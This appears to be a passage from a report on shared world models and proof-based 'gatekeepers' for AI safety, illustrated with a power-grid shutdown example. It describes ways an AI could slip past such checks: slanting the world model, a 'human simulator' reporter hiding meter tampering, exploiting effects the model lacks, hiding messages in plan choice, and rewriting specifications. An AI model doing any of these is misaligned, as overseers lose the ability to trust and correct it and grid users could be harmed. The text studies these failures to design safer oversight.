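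IEEE 2846 covers only the assumptions, because other drivers and pedestrians haven't promised anything. The grid operator has the same problem with the town's residents, who can't guarantee that they will use less than 60 megawatts, so it would have to estimate and monitor their demand.

Contracts can also be circular. Suppose the owner promises to run the plant as long as Substation B has power, and the operator promises power at Substation B as long as the plant is running. In a blackout, neither condition holds, so both organisations have kept their promises. They can fix this by putting times in the contracts. Each promises to keep going for the next minute if the other was working during the previous minute. If both are working at the start, neither can stop without someone breaking a promise.

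ARIA's planned meta-ontology, the common foundation for different kinds of model, could help with such checks. The operator and the hospital could each prove a guarantee from their own kind of model, and software would then only need to confirm that the two guarantees are compatible at Substation B.

The disadvantage of a contract is that it provides no prediction once an assumption fails. If the plant has a cracked turbine and the safest repair would leave Substation B without power for 14 hours, the hospital's contract doesn't show whether one ward or all of them would lose power. The gatekeeper could only refuse the repair or pass the decision to people, who would need the hospital's detailed model to make it.

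## Can AI systems do the building and the upkeep?

AI systems can draft an ontology in minutes, review mappings for a fraction of a cent each and write working simulations from plain-language rules. Most of the labour that the semantic web lacked is therefore becoming cheap, which is the best reason to expect a shared world model to fare better than the semantic web did. People can't hand the checking over to AI as easily, because no software can confirm that a model matches the world.

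In the semantic web's early years, a hospital employee would have had to learn RDF, convert the wiring diagrams into triples, and repeat the conversion after every change. An AI system could now read the diagrams, fuel invoices and maintenance logs, write the entries, and check for changes every night, without anyone at the hospital having to learn RDF.

Cheap labour also weakens the incentive problem. The hospital has little to gain from contributing, but a small gain is enough if contributing costs almost nothing. Poor tools, the most common complaint among the semantic web's own supporters, matter less when software does the writing. AI systems can also do work that nobody would pay a person to do, such as asking 20 organisations what they mean by "available capacity", comparing all 190 pairs of answers, and asking again next month. With AI systems, upkeep doesn't depend on people staying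 interested after a grant ends, and each new version of the systems tends to do the work better.

### Drafting an ontology

*Open Ontologies* (Rovai, 2026) describes software that lets a language model write an ontology, query it and check it for contradictions. Rovai tried it on a well-known tutorial in which people spend about four hours building an ontology of pizzas. The language model took less than five minutes and covered 95 of the tutorial's 99 classes. However, the tutorial has been online for years, so the model had probably seen it in training, an advantage it would not have with the hospital's wiring.

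Engineers often decide what an ontology must contain by writing *competency questions* that it should be able to answer, such as "Which wards lose power if Substation B fails?" *A Comparative Study of Competency Question Elicitation Methods from Ontology Requirements* (2025) compared questions written by ontology engineers, templates and language models. The engineers' questions were the most suitable, and only theirs captured requirements that the source material left implicit. The language models' questions overlapped little with the engineers' or with one another's. *Characterising LLM-Generated Competency Questions* (2026) concludes that no single model covers all the requirements and recommends combining several models and having people refine the results.

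A missing question would be a worse problem for a gatekeeper than a clumsily worded one. If nobody asks what else draws power from Line 7 at night, the ontology may have no way to represent the data centre's equipment tests.

Researchers are still working out how to measure whether a generated ontology is complete. *CQ4OE* (2026) notes that earlier evaluations rarely specified which classes, properties and rules each competency question requires. Its benchmark specifies them for 118 questions from six ontologies.

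### Proposing and reviewing mappings

Language models are very good at finding exact equivalents between medical terms, but much worse when the best match is a broader term. In *AgentMap*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system in which several language-model agents take a term from one ontology and search another for an equivalent or, if there is none, the closest broader term. To test the search for broader terms, they deleted some of the true equivalents, so the correct answer became the term one level up.

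| Subject | Accuracy when an equivalent exists | Accuracy when only a broader term exists |
|---|---|---|
| Body parts | 96% | 35% |
| Drugs | 98% | 38% |
| Diseases | 94% | 51% |
| Food | 75% | 17% |

The right-hand column is a little harsh because it marks true but overly general answers as wrong, such as matching "diesel generator" with "equipment" instead of "backup supply". A false equivalent would be more dangerous to a gatekeeper, but the scores don't separate the two kinds of mistake. Song and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025, so current models would probably do better. But most of the grid's difficult terms, such as the owner's "available capacity", have no exact equivalent in the operator's ontology.

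Language models also had mixed results in OAEI's 2025 contest for matching software. *Agent-OM Results for OAEI 2025* (Qiang, Wang and Taylor, 2025) describes an entry that relies on commercial language models. Abd Nikooie Pour and colleagues report that it scored 0.92 for anatomy on a combined measure of precision and recall, just behind Matcha's 0.94. On one pair of tumour vocabularies it scored only 0.21, while LogMap, which doesn't use a language model, scored 0.74. Agent-OM did better across languages, and was the first system to propose any matches between French and Italian terms in a test on archaeology.

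Success on public tests may not carry over to private data. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) cites work by Macilenti and colleagues, who tried a prompting method from OAEI's tests on a larger, unpublished pair of ontologies. The method lost most of its accuracy. They attributed this to the greater number of possible matches and the presence of broader and narrower terms, both of which the grid would have.

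Combining old and new methods looks more promising. *Large Language Models as Oracles for Ontology Alignment* describes a version of LogMap that decides the easy mappings itself and sends only the doubtful ones to a language model. Across nine medical tasks, the best language model accepted 82% of the correct mappings it reviewed and 27% of the incorrect ones. LogMap did about as well using that model as it did using a simulated expert who was wrong 20% of the time.

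That language model is not a very good expert, but it is cheap, at one to four cents per thousand questions. At four cents, asking one question about each of the 100,000 statements in the grid model would cost $4. Real questions would need more context and a better language model, but even at 1,000 times the price, the total would be $4,000.

Language models are also getting better at reviewing mappings. On the anatomy task, Gemini 1.5 Flash accepted 68% of the incorrect mappings, while Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 26% and still recognised 95% of the correct ones. *LLM Driven Justified Ontology Alignment* (2026) reports good results for terms with similar names but weaker results when the model had to separate related meanings. It recommends language models as assistants to experts who have to keep two changing ontologies aligned.

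### World models written as code

A shared world model also has to make predictions, and AI systems can write the programs that make them. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026) gave a small language model the rules of three simple worlds in plain English. One was a software team in which shortcuts build up a "debt" that later causes bugs. The language model wrote a program to calculate the next state from the current state and an action. The researchers accepted a program only if it ran properly and satisfied constraints they had declared in advance.

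The accepted programs exactly predicted all 24 test runs of 20 steps each. When the same language model predicted each step instead of writing a program, it got none of the runs right because errors carried over from one step to the next. The program for the software team ran about 15,000 steps a second, while the language model took three seconds per step. An engineer can also read, dispute and correct a program, which matters even more for oversight.

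The language model had the complete rules in this test. In another test, Schwoebel and colleagues gave it only records of what had happened. Its programs were right in 43% of test cases, and a model four times the size did no better. The records came from random actions, which seldom built up enough debt to show how debt causes bugs, so no model, however capable, could have worked out the rule from them.

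The grid has the same problem because its records contain no shutdown at noon. Agreement with past records can also be misleading. A program that looked up the most similar past case reproduced all eight ordinary runs, but it was right in only 30% of test cases chosen to cover all the rules.

Experiments can fill such gaps. Schwoebel and colleagues compared two ways of identifying a hidden rule from 108 candidates. A program that chose informative actions found the exact rule after 11 steps on average, while one that watched random actions never identified two of the five test rules. But the operator won't let an AI system overload Line 7 as an experiment, so its engineers would have to supply the rule or find a safe way to test the equipment.

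Passing the automatic checks was also weak evidence that a program was correct. When an even smaller language model wrote the programs, all of them passed the checks, but none was completely right. Schwoebel and colleagues say that "verified" means a program respects the declared constraints, a much weaker claim than that it matches the real system.

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes a loop that would keep such programs up to date. A language model would write a world model, a *model checker* (software that calculates whether a model can break a rule, or how likely it is to) would look for problems, and the language model would then revise its work. In Delgrange's example, a delivery robot finds a warehouse corridor blocked, and the language model rewrites both the world model and the specification. Delgrange presents this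 as a research agenda and reports no experiment. Letting the AI rewrite the specification may be sensible for a delivery route, but it would defeat the purpose of a gatekeeper, because an AI system could get anything approved by redefining acceptable harm.

### What machine-checked proofs show

AI systems can do difficult formal work in mathematics. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AI system AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. It wrote its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. AI systems have improved a great deal since then. Formal work can also grow very large. Mathlib, a library of mathematics that volunteers write in Lean, has more than a million lines, while the grid model has 100,000 statements.

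Software verification is closer to what a gatekeeper would need. Verifying seL4, the core program of an operating system, took about 20 person-years. Dalrymple told ARIA that AI may make such work faster and cheaper. If it does, a safety proof for a night-time shutdown will no longer seem like too much work.

The hospital could accept such a proof without trusting its author, because a small checking program called a *trusted kernel* would reject any invalid step. Dalrymple also argued in the ARIA interview that proofs are much harder for an AI system to game than ordinary tests, because a proof has to cover every case.

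A world model has no equivalent of Lean's trusted kernel, which confirms that a theorem follows from the axioms of mathematics. Lean can't confirm that Line 7 disconnects at 80 megawatts, because that depends on a switch in a substation. Someone has to test the switch or trust a record of the test.

People also have far more to check in a world model than in a mathematical proof. To be sure that a proof in Lean proves the right thing, a mathematician has to read only the formal statement of the theorem and the definitions it uses, however long the proof is. A proof about the grid assumes 100,000 statements about the world, so people have to check those too.

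Safety specifications are hard to check for a similar reason. The requirement that a program must not crash is easy to state, and nobody disagrees with it. But a proof might cover only inputs up to a certain size, and anyone who relies on the program would have to notice that it could still crash on larger ones. "Do not harm the hospital" is much harder to express, and an AI system could easily write a precise version that looks right but leaves out the clinic across the road.

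### Can people keep up with the reviewing?

Having an AI system write statements saves people little work if they have to check all of them, but they could check far fewer. Software can list the assumptions that a proof uses, so if approving a shutdown depends on ten of 100,000 statements, an engineer can review only those ten.

Organisations could also check a random sample of the AI system's changes. If it makes 5,000 changes a year and engineers find no mistakes in a sample of 300, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the changes are wrong. If each review takes half an hour, checking the sample takes 150 hours, compared with 2,500 hours for checking every change.

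However, 1% of 5,000 is still 50 wrong entries, and the calculation assumes that an engineer who sees a mistake will recognise it. Neither method is much use for finding omissions. If the data centre is missing from the model, it won't appear in the list of assumptions or in the sample, but the hospital's staff might think of it because they have seen the lights dim.

### When both AI systems make the same mistake

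The AI system that writes the world model might also overlook the same things as the AI system the gatekeeper checks. Suppose the plant owner's AI system overlooks a serious hazard in 5% of its plans, and the system that writes the model leaves out 5% of hazards. If their mistakes are independent, the gatekeeper catches 95% of the dangerous plans, and only 0.25% of all plans are both dangerous and approved. But if the two systems learned from similar data, the model might leave out 60% of the hazards that the owner's system overlooks. The gatekeeper would then catch only 40% of the dangerous plans, and 3% of all plans would be both dangerous and approved.

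The 60% is invented, and a real gatekeeper's value would depend heavily on the true figure. Using AI systems from different companies should lower that figure. The studies of competency questions offer some support for this, because different language models generated different questions and so presumably had different gaps. But systems given the same faulty equipment manual could all repeat its error, and comparing their outputs would not reveal it.

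People need an efficient way to find where the AI systems differ. "By Their Fruits You Will Know Them" compares formal versions of laws by the decisions they encode, and the same idea could work for the grid. Two AI systems could write separate models, software could run thousands of imaginary shutdowns through both, and engineers would review only the shutdowns that one model allowed and the other blocked.

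An AI system might also deliberately slant the world model so that its own plans pass. This suggests that the plant owner's AI system can write the proofs, since the trusted kernel will reject a bad one whatever the author's motives. It should not write the world model or the safety specification, because they have no comparable protection.

### Would anyone still need a shared model?

Language models might make a shared world model unnecessary. An AI system can read the operator's manuals, the owner's repair schedule and the hospital's emails as they are. It could notice that "available capacity" has two meanings, ask which one applies, and predict what a shutdown would do. A second AI system, from another company, could read the same documents and raise objections. Nobody would have to agree on an ontology or maintain a separate model, and the organisations already have reasons to keep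 the documents up to date.

Some evidence suggests that structured data still helps. Rovai tested how well Claude Opus 4 could identify the relations and rules in nine ontologies. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored 0.43 when it had to guess from lists of names alone, 0.32 when it could read the ontology's raw file, and 0.72 when it had tools for querying the file. The developer of the tools ran this test only once, with an older language model, and the raw files were in a technical notation harder to read than ordinary prose. The result therefore shows that language models need good tools to use formal data, but not that they need formal data. The finding that AI systems made fewer errors with XBRL tags than with ordinary company reports is more relevant, although better language models may close that gap.

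Accountability is a stronger reason to keep a formal model. If an AI system approves a shutdown after reading 500 documents, the hospital can't be sure that the system's explanation reflects how it decided. With a formal model, the hospital can find the entry for its diesel, correct it, and rerun the check to see whether the verdict changes. The verifier also needs a formal model, because a proof has to start from definite assumptions.

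Instead of maintaining a permanent model, an AI system could read the documents for each decision and write a small model with perhaps 20 assumptions. The operator, the plant owner and the hospital would correct it, the verifier would use it, and everyone could then throw it away. This would avoid much of the mapping and nearly all of the upkeep.

It would also take people's time for every decision, which is reasonable when a power plant closes for repairs but impossible when an AI system takes thousands of actions a day. For frequent actions, the organisations would want to save and reuse the assumptions they had already approved. They would then need to track which ones were out of date, and would soon be maintaining a shared model again.

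### Which costs fall, and which remain

AI systems should do most of the work of converting records, drafting ontologies, writing simulation code and finding proofs. They should also greatly reduce the work people do on routine upkeep, provided that somebody records the changes in a form the systems can read. Mapping will take less human work too, although people will still have to settle the near-matches that affect safety.

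AI systems may make some problems worse. AI agents can send far more queries than people, so the operator might need more computing power. An AI system that reads the hospital's emails and invoices could expose more than a short list of published facts would. Lying also becomes easier, because a plant owner who wants to exaggerate the danger of keeping a turbine running can have an AI system produce detailed, consistent false maintenance records.

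Physical measurement and negotiation still take people time and effort. An AI system can remind the hospital to check its generator, but an engineer has to start it and see whether the wards keep their power. An AI system could also suggest in seconds how much risk the hospital should bear so that the plant can close for repairs, but the hospital and the plant owner would still have to agree to it.

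## Can an AI system's own concepts be translated into the shared model?

Researchers can translate some of an AI system's concepts into terms people understand, but the translations still get too many details wrong for a safety check to rely on them. A gatekeeper can often work without these translations, because it only has to predict what a proposed action would do. This approach works for simple commands to well-understood equipment, but it works badly for messages, new software and other actions whose effects the shared model has no terms for.

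In research on AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, ontology mismatch usually means a gap between people's concepts and those an AI system has learned. For example, an AI system trained on millions of readings from the grid might predict the flow on Line 7 very well, using patterns that correspond to no line, substation or load. When two organisations mean different things by "available capacity", their engineers can ask each other what they mean, but nobody chose the AI system's patterns, so there is no engineer to ask about them.

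### When a goal loses its terms

An AI system's goal can also stop matching the system's own understanding of the world when that understanding changes. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis* in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). Suppose programmers tell an agent to keep a room at a certain temperature, and define temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent then replaces classical physics with quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects. Its new ontology may not include atoms, in which case the goal would no longer describe any state of the world.

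The programmers could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of sensor readings, which don't depend on the agent's model of physics. But they want a warm room, and an agent whose only goal is a high reading could achieve it by tampering with the thermometer.

A safety specification has the same weakness as a goal. The rule "Line 7 must not carry more than 80 megawatts" can constrain a plan only if the model used to evaluate the plan contains Line 7.

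De Blanc proposes a function that translates each state in the new ontology into a state, or a mixture of states, in the old one. The agent can then score a new state by translating it and applying the old goal. To find the function, a program compares how the two models behave, ignoring the names of the states. It translates a new state into the old model, predicts the result of an action there, translates the result back, and compares it with the new model's prediction. It does the same in the other direction, and adjusts the translations until the predictions differ as little as possible.

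He tried this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four positions and then discovers that it has five. The best translation from ten runs was:

| Position in the new model | Position in the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with a probability of about half each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) |

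The goal survives because the new model still has a right-hand end. A rule against standing in position 2 would translate less well, because the new middle position would be about half forbidden and someone would have to decide what that meant.

De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states, and it takes too much computation to use on large ontologies. It also requires two models that are written out in full, whereas a neural network's model is spread across its weights.

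### The diamond in the vault

Asking the network what it knows seems easier than translating its whole ontology, but the answers might be unreliable. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why, using an imagined AI system that protects a diamond in a vault. Its predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. The system then looks for actions whose predicted footage people would approve of.

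Many of these sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one might let a thief take the diamond while the camera shows a fake. The predictor must represent the theft or the tampering somehow, or it couldn't forecast the footage correctly. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to train a *reporter*, an extra part of the network that uses the predictor's internal activity to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

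People can supply correct answers only for situations they understand. At least two kinds of reporter would give all of those answers correctly:

- A *direct translator* finds what the predictor represents about the diamond and puts it into human terms.
- A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the footage and gives that as its answer.

The direct translator and the human simulator differ only when a plan would fool people. In those cases, the direct translator reports the theft, while the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe. If people judged all the training examples correctly, both fit the examples equally well. If people got a few wrong, training would favour the human simulator, because the simulator would copy their mistakes.

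On the grid, an AI system might find a plan that makes the meter on Line 7 read 60 megawatts when the line is carrying 85. Engineers who saw the reading would call the line safe, and a human simulator would too.

Christiano and colleagues consider several remedies and find a possible failure for each. In one, a person secretly tampers with the camera and then labels the footage truthfully. But a reporter could still match those labels by drawing the best conclusion that any person could reach from the footage, and it would miss tampering that relied on physics nobody knows. Developers could instead penalise complicated reporters, hoping that simulating a person is more complicated than translating. However, translating gets more complicated as the predictor's concepts get further from ours, while simulating a person does not.

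The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes another approach, which uses pairs of situations with identical footage, where the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other. A human simulator has to give the same answer to both, so developers could reward reporters whose answers depend on what really happened. However, a reporter's answers can differ between the two situations without being true. The center's follow-up, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, focuses on distinguishing a prediction that the diamond will stay from a prediction that it will only appear to stay. A gatekeeper could use that distinction even without a full translation.

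These arguments don't show that real networks become human simulators. Christiano and colleagues deliberately reject any method for which they can imagine a failure, however unlikely. They also doubt that an AI system would think in terms of fundamental physics, and worry more about messy internal concepts that people wouldn't recognise as concepts.

### What an agent's choices reveal

Researchers may be able to recover part of an AI system's world model without looking inside the system. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that any agent that is good enough at a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned a model of its environment, and that the model can be recovered from the agent's choices.

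Their algorithm gives the agent goals it can meet in two ways and records which way it chooses. For example, the agent might have to commit to one of two outcomes, either that a generator starts more than 95 times in 100 attempts or that it starts 95 times or fewer. A researcher can raise the threshold until the agent's choice switches, and use that point to estimate the probability that the generator starts.

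The proof limits the error in each estimated probability to

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where P is the true probability, n is the greatest number of sub-goals the agent can handle in sequence, and δ is how far its success rate may fall below that of a perfect agent. Suppose n is 101 and δ is 10%. If an action has a 50% chance of leading to some result, the estimate will be within about 7 percentage points, which is useful. If the true probability is 0.001, the limit in the grid's safety specification, the error could be as large as 0.0047. The estimate could then be zero or more than five times the true figure. Getting the error below 0.0005 would require an agent that could handle nearly 9,000 sub-goals in a row. These are worst cases, and Richens and colleagues recovered accurate models in experiments even from agents that fell well short of the theorem's requirements. But an agent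 can be very capable without having learned much about rare events, which matter most to a gatekeeper.

The theorem also assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and fixed rules, and that the agent can get from any state to any other and always sees the complete state. It requires the agent to competently pursue whatever goal it receives, which an AI system trying to mislead its overseers could choose not to do. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent cares only about the immediate result of its next action, its choices reveal nothing useful about the probabilities.

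The biggest limitation for translation is that the researcher has to supply the states. The algorithm can estimate how often "the generator starts" follows from an action, but it can't discover a state that nobody thought to list. The theorem therefore supports the argument by Dalrymple and colleagues that a capable AI system implies an accurate world model, but it doesn't show whether people could read the parts of that model that use unfamiliar concepts.

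### Teaching people new concepts

Research on chess suggests that people can learn some of an AI system's own concepts. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind system, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero's internal activity for concepts that lead it to choose a sequence of moves. They kept a concept only if it contained information missing from AlphaZero's representations of human games and another AI system could learn it and use it to choose better moves.

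They then gave four of the world's top grandmasters chess positions that illustrated the concepts. After seeing AlphaZero's moves, the grandmasters got better at finding the moves it would choose in positions based on the same concepts. In one position, most players would continue an attack on the king's side of the board by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead withdraws its queen so it can regroup its pieces on the other side.

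This is encouraging, but nobody wrote the concepts down. Schut and colleagues didn't need new vocabulary because the grandmasters could generalise from examples. An engineer might learn to recognise a dangerous pattern on the grid after seeing 20 examples, but a verifier needs a definition. The study also can't show how many of AlphaZero's concepts people can't learn, because the researchers selected for concepts that were easy to teach and looked only for ones that the network stores in a particularly simple form.

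### Turning internal activity into text

Anthropic has developed a more general method, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). It trains two copies of a language model together. The first describes a piece of the original model's internal activity in ordinary text, and the second tries to reconstruct the activity from that text alone. More accurate reconstructions earn a higher reward. People don't grade the descriptions, so this training doesn't directly reward a description for matching what people believe, whereas training the vault's reporter might.

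The reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the original activity. They stayed nearly as good when the researchers paraphrased the text or translated it into French, which suggests the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words rather than in a hidden code.

The descriptions can also identify concepts that affect behaviour. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to finish a rhyming couplet, the text indicated that the model planned to end with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the text, converted the edited text back into internal activity, and used the difference to alter the model's activity. The couplet changed to match about half the time. This is better evidence than the readable chessboards that Balogh and Jelasity reconstructed, because most of those boards had no causal role in the next move.

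However, the descriptions often contain false details. For a passage about a Korean dynasty's records, a description might correctly identify the subject but name a king or document that the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend trusting general themes over specific claims and giving more weight to claims that recur. They could measure these errors by comparing the descriptions with the passage, but they have no such check on claims about what the model believes.

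A gatekeeper needs the details to be right, because a description that correctly reports a concern about overloaded lines but names Line 9 instead of Line 7 could send engineers to the wrong substation. An investigator can use even that description as a lead. For example, when an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, the descriptions suggested that it had decided the user was really a Russian speaker, which led the researchers to faulty training data.

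Anthropic's interpretability team had hoped to explain networks' mechanisms completely, but this has proved difficult, according to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026). Translating internal activity into text is going better, and Anthropic now monitors its deployed models with systems built on tools that do this. Lindsey cautions that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard. The need for them is growing because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

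Some researchers think the gap is smaller than it seemed. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, proposes as a working hypothesis that people can now understand most individual neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that single neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained for the task. Even if Cammarata is right, understanding what individual neurons respond to is only a first step toward expressing a whole plan in the grid's ontology.

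### Does a gatekeeper need the translation?

Supporters of gatekeepers can reply that an AI system's concepts don't need to be translated, because a gatekeeper checks only the actions the system proposes. If the system proposes shutting the plant down from 3 to 6 a.m., the verifier can calculate the effect on Line 7 without knowing which concepts led to the proposal.

The reply is right about chess. AlphaZero's queen move may reflect an idea that no person has, but anyone can write the move down, and the rules determine every position that could follow. A gatekeeper whose only job was to prevent checkmate in the next three moves could check those positions without understanding AlphaZero's strategy.

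No one has a complete set of rules for how the grid behaves. Suppose the shared model records the plant's output as an average for each minute, and the AI system proposes alternating between 38 and 42 megawatts every few seconds. The average is 40, so the proposal passes verification. But the alternation might match a natural oscillation in the wider grid and amplify it, the way well-timed pushes make a swing go higher, until protective switches disconnect distant lines. The gatekeeper has an exact description of what the AI system will do, but its model has no term for the effect. Christiano and colleagues describe a similar attack on the vault, in which the AI system corrupts a computer's memory through a property of transistors that people don't know about.

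The difficulty has therefore moved from describing the AI system's thoughts to describing the action's effects. How serious it is depends on the action:

| Proposed action | Can the shared model describe the effects that matter? |
|---|---|
| Opening a switch or closing the plant for repairs | Usually, because engineers have long experience of such actions |
| Varying the plant's output | Yes for slow changes within a tested range, but not for every possible pattern |
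| Installing new control software | Yes for narrow properties, such as never exceeding a set output, but not for everything the software might affect |
| Adding a new chemical to the cooling water | Only for effects that someone has tested |
| Sending the hospital a message | Rarely, because the effects depend on how the staff react |

People can write down every action in the table exactly, down to the last line of code or word of the message. The actions with predictable effects work through a few known physical channels, have a short time to take effect, and resemble actions people have already tried. The model could list everything the staff might do in response to the message, but some of those responses would be harmful, so a cautious gatekeeper would block almost any message.

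The operator can make more actions checkable by restricting what the AI system may request. For example, it could accept only a short list of commands and allow the plant's output to change at most once every 15 minutes. The AI system then couldn't cause the oscillation by varying the plant's output, even if nobody at the operator knew about the effect. This requires no translation, but it gives up some of the benefit of a system that understands the grid better than its engineers do. If the AI system discovered that rapid changes in output could calm a dangerous oscillation, the gatekeeper would refuse those too, until engineers had added oscillations to the shared model and tested the claim.

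## What happens to the safety check when the shared model is wrong?

A wrong entry in a shared world model can lead a gatekeeper to approve a dangerous action and attach a valid proof that the action is safe, whereas a wrong fact in web data spoils a search result. Even a strong proof can't give more assurance than the model it relies on, and there is little evidence about how often the model is wrong about rare disasters.

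### The limit on any proof

Suppose the verifier proves that a night-time shutdown has at most a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm, according to the shared model. The model is "right" about this shutdown if everything the proof assumes about it is true. The law of total probability divides the real risk into two parts:

P(harm) = P(harm | right) × P(right) + P(harm | wrong) × P(wrong)

The proof limits only P(harm | right), which is at most one in a million. It says nothing about P(harm | wrong), which could be as high as 1. Therefore

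P(harm) ≤ proved bound + P(wrong)

If there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong about the shutdown, the right-hand side is 1.0001%. The check can therefore only guarantee a bound of about 1%, which is ten times the 0.1% limit in the grid's safety specification. A proof with a bound of one in a billion would make almost no difference. Halving the chance of model error would nearly halve the total.

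This is a worst case, since many errors do no harm. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a report that puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. They suppose the report's argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The total risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Similarly, if only one in 100 errors about a shutdown led to harm, the grid's risk would be about 0.01%, well within the limit. But nobody can use the model to prove the one-in-100 figure, because that figure describes what happens when the model is wrong.

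The formula (1 − ε)ⁿ, from Dalrymple and colleagues, applies similar reasoning to a series of decisions, with a new chance of error at each step. But many errors in a shared model would persist from one decision to the next. If the operator has recorded the wrong limit for Line 7, every decision about the line will rely on that limit until somebody corrects it.

### How likely is an error?

Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its background theory, its model of the particular case and its calculations, all of which must be sound. For the grid, the theory is the physics of electricity, which engineers understand well. Machine-checked proofs help by removing most mistakes in calculation, which are common. Ord and colleagues cite audits that found errors in about 88% of real-world spreadsheets, and a sample of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of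 statistical results were flawed.

Nobody has measured how often a shared world model would be wrong. Published science offers a rough guide. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top journals. They treat this as a lower bound on the share of papers with serious flaws. The error rate for the grid's shared model may be higher than 1%, because entries go out of date and mappings between the organisations' terms can be wrong.

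Some errors also stay hidden until conditions are extreme. A standard search routine in Java had a bug that went unnoticed for nine years because it appeared only with very large lists. An error in the model's description of an overloaded line could likewise stay hidden until the line exceeded its limit.

### An AI system can find the errors

The chance of error also depends on how the AI system chooses its plans. Suppose the model wrongly passes one in 1,000 unsafe plans. If the AI system submitted one unsafe plan at random, the plan would have a 0.1% chance of passing. If it submitted 1,000 unsafe plans, and the model's mistakes about them were independent, the chance of at least one passing would be about 63%.

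Even if an AI system intends no harm, searching for the most efficient plan that passes the check will tend to lead it to plans that look efficient because the model omits a danger. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 works that concentrates on learned models, describes the same problem in systems that plan with a model's predictions. It also cites research showing that accurate prediction of the next step doesn't always come with good control. The model's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on the plans that an AI system selects.

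*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) suggests giving the AI system less choice. If the verifier had to prove that a plan was the only correct solution, the AI system could only submit that plan or decline to answer. This would stop it from hiding a harmful message or side effect in its choice between several acceptable plans. It wouldn't fully solve the grid's problem, because the plan that a faulty model rates cheapest may be the one that exploits the fault. The operator could also limit how many plans the AI system may submit, and investigate if the gatekeeper keeps rejecting them.

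### Omissions and stale entries

The data centre near Line 7 is an example of an omission. A program that calculates the flow on the line adds up the listed loads, so it treats the list as complete. The operator could add an allowance for unlisted loads, but this works only if the allowance is at least as large as those loads. With the usual 50 megawatts at night and an allowance of 20, the total would be 70, below the line's limit of 80. But the data centre's tests draw 35 megawatts, which would bring the real total to 85.

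Learned models leave things out too. *World Models* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows two consecutive frames of a model-generated driving video in which some of the cars in a car park disappear. An entry in a written model won't disappear like this, but somebody has to think to add it.

If an entry is stale, the model may predict correctly from the wrong starting point. Wang and colleagues point out that sensor readings can each be plausible without all describing the same moment. For example, the gatekeeper might combine the plant's output at noon with the flow on Line 7 ten minutes later, after the output had changed.

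One remedy is to make entries less precise as they age. If the hospital reports 24 hours of diesel on Monday, the model could list "between 0 and 24 hours" a week later unless someone has confirmed the figure. The gatekeeper would then block more actions when entries were out of date, and the plant owner would have a reason to ask the hospital for a new reading.

The organisations don't need to check every entry equally often. Wang and colleagues call an error *decision-critical* if it changes a safety-relevant decision, such as whether a plan is acceptable. Software could look for these errors by changing one entry at a time and rerunning the check. With Line 7 at 50 megawatts that night, the verdict on the overload risk changes only if the line's true limit is below 50, so a small error in the recorded limit doesn't matter. At noon, the line carries 60 megawatts even with the plant running,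 which leaves less room for error. This test can't find missing entries, because it only changes entries that exist.

### Contradictions and lies

Contradictory entries are a different problem, because in classical logic a single contradiction can be used to prove anything. Suppose the operator states that Line 7 is in service and the plant owner states that it isn't. A program can then reason as follows:

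1. Line 7 is in service.
2. Therefore, either Line 7 is in service or the shutdown is safe.
3. Line 7 is not in service.
4. Therefore, the shutdown is safe.

Every step is valid, so a proof checker would accept the result. The same method would also prove that the shutdown is dangerous. A contradiction unrelated to the shutdown, such as one about the colour of a pylon, would be enough.

Hogan and his collaborators found 301,000 inconsistencies in 4 million RDF documents, or about one for every 13 documents. Most were values of the wrong type, but about 7,000 involved things assigned to two classes that can't overlap. A search engine can ignore most of these inconsistencies, but a verifier that used classical logic on the whole collection could prove any action safe.

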